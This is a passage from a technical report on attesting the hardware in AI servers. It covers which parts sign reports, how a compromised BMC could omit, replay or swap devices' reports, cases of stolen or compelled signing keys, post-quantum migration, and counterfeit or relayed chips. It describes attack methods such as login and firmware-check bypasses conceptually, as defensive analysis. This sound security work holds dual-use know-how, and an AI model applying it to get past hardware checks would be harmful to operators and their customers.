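| GPU | GPU | Graphics BIOS, fuses, loaded firmware | Driver on the main processor |
| Network card | Card | Firmware and its configuration | BMC |
| Main processor | External root of trust, and a TPM | UEFI firmware, bootloaders, settings | BMC, or the operating system for the TPM's report |
| BMC | External root of trust | BMC firmware | BMC |
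| NVLink switch | External root of trust | Switch firmware | BMC |
| FPGA | External root of trust | The file that configures its logic | BMC |
| CPLD | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| PCIe switch | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| Retimer | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| Power supply or power controller | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| Solid-state drive | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented |

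The CPLD is the clearest gap. NVIDIA's manual for the switch tray's BMC includes a CPLD among the parts with firmware, but NVIDIA's list of attesting parts for the tray omits it.

The evidence on retimers and PCIe switches is weaker. NVIDIA's *Version 25.02.6*, the release notes for a DGX B200 update, lists firmware versions for an Astera Labs retimer and a Broadcom PCIe switch. NVIDIA's sample firmware list for the same server shows an external root of trust for a PCIe switch but for none of the ten retimers. However, some version numbers in the sample appear to date from 2022 and 2023, before the B200 existed, so NVIDIA may have copied the list from an older product.

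Power equipment also has firmware, and NVIDIA's update guide for the GB200 rack has separate files for the power supplies and for the controller that manages them. HPE documents more about storage than NVIDIA does, and gives an example in which the BMC of one of its servers fetches measurements from a storage controller.

Even the documented rows need careful reading. According to *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a discussion on NVIDIA's developer forum, the GPU's report is not a direct check of the driver that collects it. The main processor's attestation has to cover that driver.

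The key in an external root of trust identifies the security chip, not the part beside it. On the switch tray, each security chip measures its own firmware and the two flash memories that hold the part's firmware. A passing report is therefore good evidence that approved firmware is stored next to a genuine security chip. It is weaker evidence of what the NVSwitch is running, and it doesn't show that the NVSwitch is the original one. Newer parts can narrow this gap by reporting for themselves. NVIDIA's *NVLink6 ASIC Measurements* describes a switch chip that reports hashes of its firmware and configuration, and NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a DICE certificate chain in the ConnectX-9 network card.

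### What a compromised part could do

The harm depends mostly on where a part sits. Link encryption helps with parts on the data path but does little about parts that control power or other firmware:

| Part | Possible harm | Effect of link encryption |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe switch | Reads, alters, drops or misdirects traffic between devices | Stops reading and exposes changes, if it runs from end to end |
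| Retimer | Reads, alters or drops traffic on one connection | Same |
| CPLD | Cuts power, holds chips in reset and, on some boards, unlocks flash memory | None |
| Power supply or controller | Shuts down or destabilises the server | None |
| Solid-state drive | Reads or alters stored data, including the operating system | None, because the drive decrypts the traffic |
| BMC | Restarts the server, changes its boot source, installs firmware and hides other devices' reports | Protects data in transit, but not control of the server |

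PCIe encryption can run end to end between two devices or separately on each link. With per-link encryption, a PCIe switch decrypts the traffic before sending it on, so a compromised switch can read it. End-to-end encryption prevents this, but the switch can still drop or delay packets. Alibaba Cloud describes a similar limit in its confidential GPU service, where only encrypted data crosses the PCIe connection between the processor and GPU, but the host can still reset the GPU.

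A retimer is a less convenient place for an attack than a switch. It handles only one connection and has little room for extra code, so an attacker would struggle to store or search the traffic that passes through. Corrupting or cutting off the traffic would be much easier.

Many boards use CPLDs to turn chips on in the right order and release them from reset. On some boards, they also control which chip can write to flash memory. A compromised CPLD on such a board could help an attacker rewrite another part's firmware. If the other part attests, its next report should reveal the change. The lack of a CPLD report is therefore most serious when the other part does not attest either, or when the attack does not change stored firmware. NVIDIA does not publish the exact role of each CPLD in the DGX B300.

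A PCIe switch or BMC could also mount a relay attack within the server by sending the verifier's request to a different genuine device. The attack works only if the verifier does not check which device answered.

### Attacks on BMCs and programmable logic

The best-documented attack on a BMC uses a flaw in MegaRAC, BMC software that the firmware company AMI supplies to server makers. The security company Eclypsium disclosed the flaw, CVE-2024-54085, in March 2025 and describes it in *A Historic First*. The flaw lets an attacker bypass the login to Redfish, a standard web interface for managing servers. AMI scored its severity at 10.0, the maximum, according to Censys' *July 2 Advisory*.

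The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 25 June, citing evidence that attackers were using it. According to Eclypsium, it was the first BMC flaw on the list. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* gives 16 July as the deadline for US federal agencies to fix it or stop using the affected products. CISA's listing does not show how many servers the attackers reached or whether any were AI servers.

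AMI's software is present in at least one current AI server. Cisco (2026) published a guide in September to a server with eight NVIDIA B300 GPUs, and several of the BMC's commands have AMI's name in them. This does not mean that the server has the 2025 flaw. The guide does, however, give a good idea of what an attacker with administrator access to such a BMC could do:

- force the server off or restart it
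- start it from an installation disc image elsewhere on the network
- update the BIOS and GPU firmware
- read the screen and type as if sitting at the machine
- clear the event logs

An attacker who uses the login flaw can do all of this without altering the official BMC firmware, so the BMC's external root of trust continues to report the expected hash. Attestation can still help before an attack, because an operator can use it to find every BMC that runs a vulnerable release and update it.

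A flaw in the update check is more useful to an attacker who wants lasting access. In September 2025 the firmware security company Binarly reported two flaws, CVE-2025-7937 and CVE-2025-6198, that let an attacker bypass the check Supermicro's BMCs apply to new firmware. The BMC used a table inside the uploaded file to decide which parts of the file to hash. An attacker with administrator access could add a false table that pointed to a copy of the official data, and the BMC would then accept malicious code elsewhere in the file. One of the flaws bypassed a fix that Supermicro had issued in January. Binarly found both through research, and they are not evidence of attacks on customers.

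In May 2019 Red Balloon Security disclosed an earlier vulnerability involving programmable logic, CVE-2019-1649 or Thrangrycat, which affected many Cisco routers, switches and firewalls. Cisco used an FPGA as part of the root of trust that checked the device's boot firmware, but stored the FPGA's configuration in unprotected flash memory. An attacker who already had full control of the operating system could rewrite that configuration and disable the check. An external root of trust is valuable for an FPGA because a hash from a separate chip can reveal such a change when the FPGA itself would not report it.

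### The BMC as the collector of reports

On NVIDIA's switch tray, a remote verifier does not speak SPDM to the devices. It asks the BMC, which collects their reports:

1. The verifier logs in to the BMC and requests the list of parts that can attest.
2. It downloads each part's certificate chain.
3. It requests signed measurements from one part and supplies a nonce.
4. The BMC sends the part an SPDM request and stores the answer.
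5. The verifier downloads the answer and checks it.

NVIDIA acknowledges that the remote verifier cannot observe the exchange between the BMC and the part. A malicious BMC cannot forge the part's signature, but it can still mislead the verifier in other ways.

The BMC can leave a part out of its component list, which is not a signed inventory. If it omits one NVSwitch, a verifier that checks only the listed parts finds four valid reports and no error. To detect the omission, the verifier needs its own record that the tray should produce five reports.

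A BMC can replay an old report. Suppose it obtains a clean report from an NVSwitch on Monday, using a nonce it chose itself, and an attacker changes the switch's firmware on Tuesday. If an administrator requests a report on Wednesday without supplying a nonce, the BMC can return Monday's report, and the signature, certificate chain and hashes will be valid. The verifier can prevent this by supplying a new nonce with each request.

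Management interfaces differ on whether they require one:

| Interface | Source of the nonce |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA switch tray, through Redfish | The caller |
| NVIDIA switch tray, through the operating system's management interface | The caller, or the BMC if the caller supplies none |
| NVIDIA BlueField network card, through Redfish | The caller, for every request |
| HPE servers, through Redfish | Optional |

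NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* has the safest rule of the four because the client must generate a nonce for each BlueField request.

A dishonest BMC can substitute one part's report for another's. NVIDIA publishes a single set of reference values for the tray's two NVSwitches because they normally run the same firmware. The set excludes serial numbers and other values that differ between units. If the verifier requests a report from switch 1, the BMC could forward the request and its nonce to the security chip for switch 0. The resulting report would be fresh and would match every reference value. To detect the substitution, the verifier has to record which certificate belongs to each switch, or at least check whether both reports were signed with the same key.

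These defences depend on the verifier checking the signatures itself. If it accepts a simple "pass" from the BMC, the BMC can falsify the result.

The BMC also delivers the report on its own firmware, but the external root of trust signs that report with a key the BMC does not have. The TPM provides some independent evidence, because its reports reach the verifier through the tray's operating system and separate network ports rather than through the BMC. According to NVIDIA's earlier documentation, the TPM's reports cover the core UEFI firmware, drivers and security settings, so they cannot replace the reports on the NVSwitches or FPGA.

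### Projects to attest the whole server

*Redfish SPDM Attestation Support* (Sun, 2023) proposed a common way for OpenBMC, an open-source firmware for BMCs, to collect SPDM reports. A background program finds the devices, fetches their certificates and waits for administrators to request signed measurements through Redfish. Server makers would not each have to write their own collector, but a remote verifier would still have to reach the devices through the BMC.

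The design also shows that finding every device is hard. The program can query the management bus to learn which devices support SPDM, but it cannot do this in advance on PCIe, so someone has to supply a list of device types to look for. A device whose type is not on the list goes unchecked, even if it supports SPDM.

Sun also notes that no universal method connects a device's PCIe address to its entry in the server's inventory, so each manufacturer has to make that connection. If the manufacturer makes a mistake, the operator can attribute a genuine report to the wrong card.

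OpenPRoT is an open firmware project for a platform root of trust, a security chip responsible for a whole server. OpenPRoT's *Attestation* specifies that the firmware answers SPDM requests from outside, sends requests to other devices, and checks their answers locally. If a server maker runs the firmware on a separate chip, that chip could collect evidence from the devices in place of a BMC that might be compromised. The chip would act much like the lead attester that Birkholz and colleagues describe. It could also check devices in a data centre with no outside connection.

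The remote party then has to trust the chip, and OpenPRoT leaves the chip's hardware to the manufacturer. The specification assumes that the chip's read-only code has no vulnerabilities, but the 2026 flaws in Caliptra suggest this is optimistic. OpenPRoT also lets manufacturers add plugins to interpret older or proprietary reports. This would help with mixed servers, but each plugin adds code that handles data from a possibly malicious device.

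The Open Compute Project's attestation requirements address components that do not attest most directly. They set the goal of an inventory of all security-relevant devices, including those that cannot attest. They also describe a start-up sequence in which the server keeps the main data bus in reset until it has queried the devices over a separate connection. Devices should be able to report their capabilities within 15 seconds of receiving power.

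A verifier may compare the inventory with a list of expected devices, but does not have to. Each operator decides whether to admit devices that cannot attest, and the project warns that a programmable device might falsely identify itself as one with unchangeable firmware. If an operator rejected every device without a report, a server with unattested CPLDs and power supplies would never start. In practice, the operator needs a list of exceptions, which gives an attacker a reason to imitate a device on it.

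### Evidence of uptake

NVIDIA's documentation shows that more parts now attest. The edition of NVIDIA (2024) last updated in January 2025 listed two network products that support SPDM over the management bus, the ConnectX-7 and the BlueField-3. The current list in NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* adds the ConnectX-8, the ConnectX-9, the NVLink6 switch chip and the external root of trust. NVIDIA's release notes for the GB300 rack include a signed file of reference values alongside the firmware, which makes it easier for customers to run their own verifier.

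These products do not fully meet the Open Compute Project's requirements, although NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes the work as based on the project's guidelines. The project requires SPDM 1.2 or later and fresh measurements every time, but NVIDIA's network cards use version 1.1 and do not list the fresh-measurement capability.

Support at other manufacturers is harder to judge. HPE says that its BMC, iLO, can fetch measurements from devices starting with iLO 6. In 2023, Sun called the support in OpenBMC's web server experimental, and a design document cannot show how many products now include it.

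Support in a product does not mean that operators use it. Cisco's guide to its B300 server covers installation, firmware updates and monitoring, and includes instructions to compare firmware version numbers with an approved set. Its table of management addresses has no entry for component attestation. The server may still support attestation, but an administrator who followed the guide would rely on version numbers that the BMC reports without a signature from each part. The manufacturers' documents are good evidence that signed reports are available for a growing number of parts, but they give no figures for how many operators request the reports or check the signatures.

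## Cases of leaked, stolen and compelled signing keys

Every signed report depends on private keys, and manufacturers hold several of the most powerful ones outside the device. Someone who steals one of these keys, or can order the manufacturer to use it, can defeat attestation without finding a flaw in any chip.

### What an attacker gains from each key

| Key | What an attacker can do with it | Remaining obstacles |
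|---|---|---|
| Firmware signing key | Run altered code that passes secure boot | The attacker has to install the code, and its hash matches no reference value |
| Identity certificate key | Certify false devices | Purchase records and the owner's own certificates |
| Manifest key | Declare bad firmware good | Secure boot still rejects unsigned code |
| One device's identity key | Imitate that chip, with any firmware | A verifier can reject that one identity |

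An attacker with both the firmware signing key and the manifest key can run altered code on a genuine GPU and add that code's hash to the reference values. An attacker with only the manifest key can still approve an old official release with a known flaw, which secure boot accepts unless the chip's version fuses block it.

An attacker who holds the key that signs identity certificates can create false GPUs without access to real chips. The attacker can write a program that generates a key pair, certify the public key as belonging to a new GPU, and answer SPDM requests with whatever measurements the verifier expects. The attacker can repeat this for any number of false GPUs. A key extracted from one chip provides only one identity, and a verifier that sees the same identity in two servers has good evidence of fraud.

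### Thefts and leaks

The best-known cases come from PCs and login tokens, but they show how long a remedy takes and whether it reaches devices already in use:

| Case | Keys exposed | Scale | Response | Repair in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, 2011 | Secrets inside login tokens | About 40 million tokens | Replacements offered within three months | No, only replacement |
| NVIDIA, 2022 | Two certificates for Windows software, with their private keys | Windows computers that still accepted them | Blocking rules within days | Yes |
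| MSI, 2023 | Firmware signing keys and Intel Boot Guard keys | 57 products and more than 100 products respectively | No revocation of the Boot Guard keys | Not for Boot Guard |
| PKfail, 2024 | A test key that controls secure boot | More than 200 models | Public warning about 19 months after the leak | Yes, with a new key |

RSA's tokens calculated login codes from a secret inside each token, and intruders stole the company's copies of those secrets. DICE has the same weakness if a facility generates the UDS outside the chip and keeps a copy.

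The extortion group Lapsus$ published the NVIDIA certificates after breaking into the company. Both had expired, in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them, and malware with NVIDIA's signature appeared within days. The certificates were for Windows software, so the leak did not let anyone run altered firmware inside a GPU. It still showed that an expiry date gives little protection if verifiers make exceptions for old signatures.

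The theft from MSI, a computer maker, did more lasting damage. Boot Guard checks the first firmware that a PC runs, and the manufacturer burns a hash of its key into the chipset. MSI could not change that hash in computers it had already sold, so anyone with the leaked key can sign boot firmware that those computers will accept for as long as they are in use.

PKfail arose because several manufacturers shipped products with a placeholder key from AMI, even though the key's certificate had "DO NOT TRUST" in its name. In December 2022 somebody put the private key, protected by a four-character password, in a public code repository. Binarly, which disclosed the problem, found test keys of this kind in almost 900 models, including some from 2012.

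Identity keys also leak. Google's rules for Android let manufacturers protect users' privacy by putting the same attestation key in at least 100,000 phones. People who want a modified phone to pass as an unmodified one trade keys extracted from other phones. Google can revoke a shared key, but every unmodified phone with that key then fails attestation too. DICE avoids this problem because each chip has its own key.

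In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts attestation keys from an up-to-date Intel server. They placed a device between the processor and its memory, then used the keys to forge reports about confidential virtual machines. The device cost less than $1,000, which a server's owner could easily afford. Caliptra's key vault is inside the chip, so this method should not reach its keys.

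### Orders from governments

A government can demand either the key itself or a signature made with it. In 2013 a US court ordered Lavabit, a small encrypted email company, to hand over the private key that protected all its customers' connections, although the FBI was investigating only one of them. The founder eventually complied and closed the service. In 2014 an appeals court upheld the penalties for the delay without deciding whether the demand for the key was lawful.

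On 16 February 2016 a US magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. The FBI wanted firmware that would not erase the phone after repeated wrong passcodes and would accept guesses electronically. The phone would run only firmware signed by Apple, so Apple would have had to sign it. The order let Apple restrict the firmware to that one phone and keep the phone on its own premises.

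Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks, and challenged the order. The government withdrew on 28 March, after someone else had unlocked the phone, so no higher court ruled on the question. A magistrate judge in New York had refused a similar request in February.

A chip maker could face comparable demands in several countries:

| Country | Law | Who has to help | Main uncertainty |
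|---|---|---|---|
| United States | All Writs Act, 1789 | People and companies that a court orders to assist | Whether a court can make a company write and sign new firmware |
| China | National Intelligence Law, 2017 | All organisations and citizens | How the authorities use it in practice |
| Britain | Investigatory Powers Act, 2016 | Telecommunications operators, broadly defined | Whether a chip maker counts as one |

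British law lets ministers issue a notice requiring an operator to maintain the ability to remove encryption it applied, and forbids the operator from revealing the notice. Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from Britain in February 2025 after press reports of such a notice.

These cases involved phones, email and cloud storage. There is no well-known case of a chip maker being ordered to certify a false device or publish a false reference value. Such orders can be secret, so the lack of well-known cases is weak evidence that none exist.

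### Defences against thieves and against orders

| Defence | Against a thief | Against a manufacturer under orders |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware key store | Prevents copying of the key, but not misuse through the signing service | No help with a demand for a signature |
| Several signers | One stolen key is not enough | Works if a necessary signer is beyond the government's reach |
| Separate owner signature | The thief also needs the owner's key | Blocks firmware that the owner refuses to sign |
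| Public log of firmware | Exposes unlisted firmware if verifiers check the log | Exposes special firmware, but not a hidden flaw in a general release |
| Revocation fuses | Stop the stolen key once the chip burns the fuse | No help, because the manufacturer can sign with another key |

A hardware key store signs data without releasing the key. It would probably have prevented the MSI and PKfail leaks, in which the keys were in ordinary files. It does not stop attackers who control a system that can request signatures. In 2012, attackers took over such a server at Adobe, which kept its code-signing keys in hardware, and used it to sign malicious programs. Adobe revoked the certificate about three weeks after it received samples of the programs.

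CHIPS Alliance recommends creating Caliptra's keys for LMS, a hash-based signature method, in hardware key stores in different places. This helps if one site fails, but any one of these keys is enough to produce the LMS signature. Each Caliptra image also needs a P-384 signature, so a manufacturer could assign the two signatures to different teams. A thief would then have to compromise both teams, although a government could order both to sign.

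The owner's signature protects better against an order because the manufacturer cannot supply it. The owner first has to store a hash of its key in the fuses, and it needs some way to judge what it is signing. Caliptra's images identify the version of the source code that produced them, so an owner could rebuild that version and compare the result. GPU firmware is mostly secret, so the owner has to trust the manufacturer when signing it. In passive mode, Caliptra does not control whether the GPU's own firmware starts, so the manufacturer may be able to replace that firmware without the owner's signature.

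A public log lists every official firmware hash, and its operator cannot remove an entry without leaving evidence. With Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a user's device sends data only to servers whose software is in such a log. Caliptra's boot procedure does not check a log, so the verifier would have to. Firmware made for one target would then either fail the check or appear in the public log. A malicious change in a release for all customers could still pass unnoticed, especially if outsiders cannot read the code. Independent observers also need to compare copies of the log, in case its operator shows different versions to different people.

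Owner signatures and logs protect firmware, but they do not stop a manufacturer from certifying a false device if ordered to. Owner certificates help only with chips already enrolled, so the operator needs another way to check new deliveries.

### Revocation after a theft

Caliptra can recover from some thefts that MSI's computers could not. The factory burns in a hash of a list of the manufacturer's public keys, and other fuses can later revoke individual keys:

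| Type of signature | Keys on the list |
|---|---|
| P-384 | Up to 4 |
| ML-DSA | Up to 4 |
| LMS | Up to 32 |

If a thief takes the first P-384 key on the list, the manufacturer signs a new release with the second and has chips in service revoke the first. The list cannot change, so the manufacturer has to create the spare keys before it makes the chip. If it stores all the keys together, one theft can expose every key on the list, in which case revocation no longer helps.

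As with version fuses, an uncooperative owner may indefinitely delay burning the fuse that revokes a stolen key. But Caliptra measures which of the manufacturer's keys verified its firmware, so a verifier can reject a chip that used the stolen key even before the chip burns the fuse. The chip maker has to control who can burn these fuses, since an attacker could otherwise revoke keys that the official firmware needs.

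Someone who steals the key that signs identity certificates can issue certificates with the same valid signature as the manufacturer's, so revoking the issuer also invalidates genuine chips. If the manufacturer has a complete record of the keys it certified, verifiers could accept only those. Owner certificates also let enrolled chips keep working after the issuer is revoked. The Open Compute Project's draft on owner certificates leaves revocation out of scope, so each operator needs its own procedure. For Caliptra's owner identity, CHIPS Alliance suggests keeping a list of approved certificates because there is no general revocation service.

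### Failure of an algorithm

If a signature algorithm fails completely, an attacker can forge signatures from public information alone. The effect is the same as if every firmware, certificate, manifest and device key that uses the algorithm had leaked at once. Replacing the keys does not help if the new ones use the same algorithm. The attacker may also be able to forge revocation lists.

This became an immediate planning problem in December 2026. On 2 December, Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that AI companies had told the US government about discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. US officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models.

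The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. The two companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. Both are bringing their own migrations forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. It is unclear from the announcement whether the weaknesses affect any algorithm in SPDM, DICE or Caliptra.

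NIST (2026) stated on 3 December that it had assessed the research reported by Anthropic and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organisations to speed up their transition, starting with high-risk and critical systems. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that NIST named no algorithms and warns against confusing the undisclosed weaknesses with Anthropic's published research on lattice cryptography, which underlies ML-DSA and ML-KEM. NIST's assessment probably refers to that published work, so it is weaker evidence about the undisclosed findings.

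Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no production systems, and SPDM does not use HAWK, but it is still a reason to avoid relying on a single new algorithm. SPDM 1.4 also supports SLH-DSA, which relies on hash functions instead of lattices.

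### Identity keys fixed in silicon

Changing a chip's identity is much harder than changing a website's signature algorithm, which usually takes a software update and a new certificate.

The chip's fixed code and circuits determine which type of identity key it can derive. The UDS is a random value that could seed another type of key, but a chip without the necessary code cannot derive that key at the identity layer. Updatable firmware might create a post-quantum key later in the boot, but if the old identity key certifies the new one, an attacker who can forge the old key's signature can also certify a false replacement.

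The manufacturer's best opportunity to certify the key is in the factory. CHIPS Alliance describes Caliptra's manufacturer certificate as non-renewable and the signing equipment as part of the production line. A chip already in a data centre would have to prove its identity before receiving a new certificate, and it could no longer use the old key to do so. The operator would need physical custody of the chip or some other trustworthy way to recognise it.

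The keys that verify firmware also depend on fuses and fixed code. NSA (2026) warns that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be "difficult or impossible to update after acquisition", and tells operators of national security systems to plan to replace hardware where necessary. It also wants buyers to include post-quantum requirements in their purchase contracts. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the advice came shortly before a 1 January deadline in the agency's transition programme.

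In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight technology companies support a faster transition. They include Google and Microsoft, but not AMD or NVIDIA, Caliptra's other two founders. The statement contains no timetable for replacing chips.

### The effect of post-quantum SPDM and Caliptra

Caliptra 2.x can protect new chips against the failure of one signature algorithm, because its firmware images and certificates carry both a P-384 signature and a post-quantum one. For device identity, this helps only if the verifier requires both signatures. CHIPS Alliance has not finished documenting this part, and its tables of certificate fields still list only P-384.

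SPDM 1.4 lacks hybrid signatures, but a verifier could attest a device twice, once with each algorithm, if the device has a key for each and the verifier can link both keys to that device.

DMTF (2025) announced the post-quantum support in June 2025 with other standards bodies, including those responsible for PCIe and NVMe storage. The announcement is evidence of broad support among standards groups, but it does not show that finished products exist.

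Larger messages are another obstacle. In a workshop presentation, DMTF called I2C, a slow bus often used for server management, "insufficient" for post-quantum cryptography. It also warned of limited space and advised manufacturers to build the algorithms into silicon. A rough calculation for three certificates and one signed answer shows the difference, counting only the keys and signatures:

| | P-384 | ML-DSA-87 |
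|---|---|---|
| Data per device | 672 bytes | 26,284 bytes |
| Time on a 100-kilohertz I2C bus | 0.06 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| Time for 50 devices in turn | 3 seconds | 2 minutes |

A verifier that already has the certificates needs only the signature, which takes about 0.4 seconds per device. DMTF also specifies a way to split large SPDM messages into pieces, but neither measure makes the signature smaller.

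Verifiers must stop accepting the old algorithm even after devices are upgraded. If P-384 were broken, an impostor could claim to support only P-384 and forge everything the verifier requested. The operator would have to reject P-384 altogether, even from genuine devices that support nothing else, such as the network cards in NVIDIA's documentation.

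## Counterfeit, recycled and substituted parts

A buyer can receive the wrong part even if every signing key is safe. An identity key is evidence of who made a chip, but it does not show that the chip is new, that its label is accurate, or that it is in the server the verifier means to check.

### Types of counterfeit chip

The result of an identity check depends on how the counterfeit came about:

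| Type | Origin | Identity check |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned | Somebody copied the design and made new chips | Fails |
| Remarked | Somebody put a better model's label on a genuine chip | Passes, but may reveal the true model |
| Recycled | Somebody removed a chip from old equipment and sold it as new | Passes |
| Overproduced | The factory made more chips than the designer ordered | Depends on who issues the certificates |
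| Defective | Somebody sold chips that had failed the factory's tests | Depends on when the factory certifies them |

A cloner can reproduce a chip's circuits but not its certified key, because DICE derives that key from a secret unique to each chip. To pass attestation, a clone would need a secret extracted from a genuine chip or a certificate made with a stolen signing key.

A remarked chip has a valid key, so the verifier has to compare the model in the signed report with the label. The model field may not be specific enough for this. In a sample GPU report from Intel (2026), the field contains "GB100", the name of a chip design, although the product on Intel's list of supported GPUs is the B200. If a manufacturer sells several products based on one design, the verifier needs another field to tell them apart.

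Whether attestation catches overproduced chips depends on who controls certification. If a designer orders 10,000 chips and its own server issues exactly 10,000 certificates, the factory's 10,001st chip has no certificate and fails. But if the factory holds the issuing key, it can certify the extra chip, which then passes.

Recycled chips are the hardest for attestation to catch, because a chip's key doesn't change with use. NVIDIA says its attestation proves that a GPU is genuine and runs authentic firmware, but both can be true of a worn-out GPU. Some designs leave clues of earlier use. For example, if a Caliptra chip sold as new already has a minimum security version number (SVN) of 7 in its fuses, it has probably been in service, unless the factory burned those fuses. But a chip whose first owner never raised the minimum has no such mark.

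According to *A Non-invasive Technique to Detect Authentic/Counterfeit SRAM Chips* (2021), recycled chips account for more than 80% of the counterfeit market. That figure comes from older research on electronics in general, so the share among AI server parts may be very different. Estimates of the total cost are even less certain. The same paper gives $169 billion, while an Intel white paper by Cabre, Chaudhari and Chowdhury, *Platform Security Services Overview*, gives about $250 billion, citing a 2011 US congressional hearing.

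### Counterfeits in Cisco and GPU equipment

The largest well-documented case in data-centre equipment involved Onur Aksoy, a Florida dealer sentenced in May 2024 to six and a half years in prison. He imported tens of thousands of counterfeit Cisco network devices from China and Hong Kong through at least 19 companies and took in more than $100 million. US customs seized about 180 shipments between 2014 and 2022, but the business continued, and some of the devices reached hospitals, schools and the US military.

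Most of these devices were older, cheaper Cisco models rather than clones. Counterfeiters had altered these models, some of which had been discarded, to look like new, more expensive ones. According to US prosecutors, the counterfeiters often added components to get around Cisco's check that the hardware was authentic.

In *The Fake Cisco* (2020), Janushkevich of the security company F-Secure examined two counterfeit Cisco switches and found how one of them bypassed software verification. An added circuit exploited a race condition in the fixed boot code by changing data while the switch was loading its software. He found no backdoor in either switch. In both this case and the prosecution, the check ran inside the counterfeit, where the counterfeiter could interfere with it. An SPDM verifier outside the device is harder to fool this way, though it still depends on the device protecting its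 key.

Some sellers of consumer graphics cards have rewritten the firmware on old cards so that the computer displays a newer model's name. The practice was common enough that GPU-Z, a diagnostic program, added a warning for altered NVIDIA cards in 2018. There is no well-known case of an AI data-centre GPU altered to pass as a better one. Buyers of such GPUs would quickly notice missing speed or memory, but wear is much harder to detect.

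### Records of sold chips

A manufacturer can expose many recycled and overproduced chips by keeping a record of every chip it has sold. *ICtoken* (2024) proposes keeping these records on a blockchain. The first owner enrols a chip after manufacture and later transfers its record to the company that mounts the chip on a circuit board. Each owner updates the record as the chip moves into a finished device. If a chip is offered as new but the registry lists it as part of a finished device, it is probably recycled. An overproduced chip should have no entry in the registry.

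The registry works only if every owner updates it. A scrap dealer who buys a server for its GPUs has little reason to record the sale, and the registry doesn't help a buyer who never looks up the chip. Serial numbers are also easy to copy, so a counterfeiter can mark a fake with the number of a chip that is legitimately for sale. With attestation, the registry can hold each chip's public key instead, and a buyer can make the chip prove that it has the matching private key.

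Other methods cover less. Electrical tests help only against recycled chips, according to *Towards the Avoidance of Counterfeit Memory* (2019). Hardware metering, which keeps a chip from working until its designer unlocks it, gives the designer control after manufacture but requires hardware changes and a separate unlocking step for each chip.

### Platform certificates

While a registry tracks individual chips, a platform certificate lists the parts of a whole computer. The manufacturer signs the certificate before shipment. It can give each part's maker, model, serial number and revision. It also names a key in the computer's TPM, to tie the list to that machine. NIST demonstrated the method in Special Publication 1800-34 (2022), a practical guide to checking computers on delivery.

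The buyer checks the manufacturer's signature, has the TPM prove that it holds the named key, and compares the list with the parts that software finds in the machine. If the list has a drive with serial number 1001 and the software finds 2002, somebody has replaced the drive.

This comparison has the same weakness as a sticker, because a malicious drive can report serial number 1001 when the software asks. The stronger version lists each part's certificate, and the part must sign an SPDM challenge with the matching key. Cabre and colleagues planned to move Intel's supply-chain service in this direction, from a TPM alone to a root of trust that uses DICE and SPDM. They wanted the buyer to be able to verify "same components in the same places", with the same firmware and settings as at shipment. The white paper describes a service in development, so it is evidence only of the plan.

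Replacing a part during a repair makes the list out of date, so the manufacturer or owner has to sign an update. Anyone who can sign updates can also approve a counterfeit. Parts that cannot attest can appear in the list only by serial number or description.

### Physically unclonable functions

A physically unclonable function (PUF) uses tiny manufacturing differences as a chip's fingerprint. One common type relies on SRAM, a kind of fast memory. When the power comes on, each memory cell settles at 0 or 1 before any software writes to it, and most settle at the same value each time.

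Suppose a manufacturer records the start-up pattern of 1,000 cells in a chip. When the same chip starts again, perhaps 50 cells differ because of noise. A different chip would differ in about 500. A verifier that accepts up to 150 differences could easily tell the two chips apart.

A chip can also turn the pattern into a secret key, using error correction to remove the noise. DICE could use such a value as its unique device secret (UDS). The secret would then exist only while the chip had power, so an attacker could not read it from fuses under a microscope. De Freitas and colleagues cite DeviceVeil, which uses a PUF in each USB device to authenticate it to the operating system.

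PUFs make chips harder to copy, but they do not reveal that a chip has been recycled, because it keeps its original fingerprint. An impostor can also forward a challenge to the genuine chip, and an attacker who obtains the derived key while the chip is running can use it elsewhere.

### A relay to a genuine chip elsewhere

A counterfeit device in slot 3 of a server could relay the verifier's request to a genuine GPU in another building. The GPU's response would pass every check because none of them confirms that it came from slot 3.

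A time limit can rule out distant relays, but the roughly one second that an SPDM device can request for its cryptographic operations is too long. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so one second is enough for a round trip to anywhere on Earth. A verifier could set a stricter limit. If the GPU normally answers in 8 milliseconds and the verifier allows 9, the genuine chip can be at most about 100 kilometres away. But 100 metres of cable adds only a microsecond to the round trip, far less than the normal variation in signing time, so a practical limit cannot rule out a relay to a chip in another room.

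Link encryption is more useful. If the host sends its link keys inside an SPDM session with the attested GPU, the impostor can forward the messages but cannot read the keys, so it cannot decrypt or process the customer's data. It would have to forward all the traffic to the genuine GPU, at up to about 64 gigabytes per second in each direction on a current PCIe connection. Even then, the genuine GPU would be doing the work, and only the claim about its location would be false.

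*PRA-TLS*, an attestation protocol for applications, uses a key that depends on the machine. An isolated program on the machine that receives the request encrypts the nonce under this key, and a second isolated program must decrypt it. If an attacker has relayed the request, the two programs are on different machines and derive different keys, so decryption fails. The method, as described, covers two programs on one processor. A processor and a GPU from different manufacturers would first need a shared secret.

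### One chip answering for several

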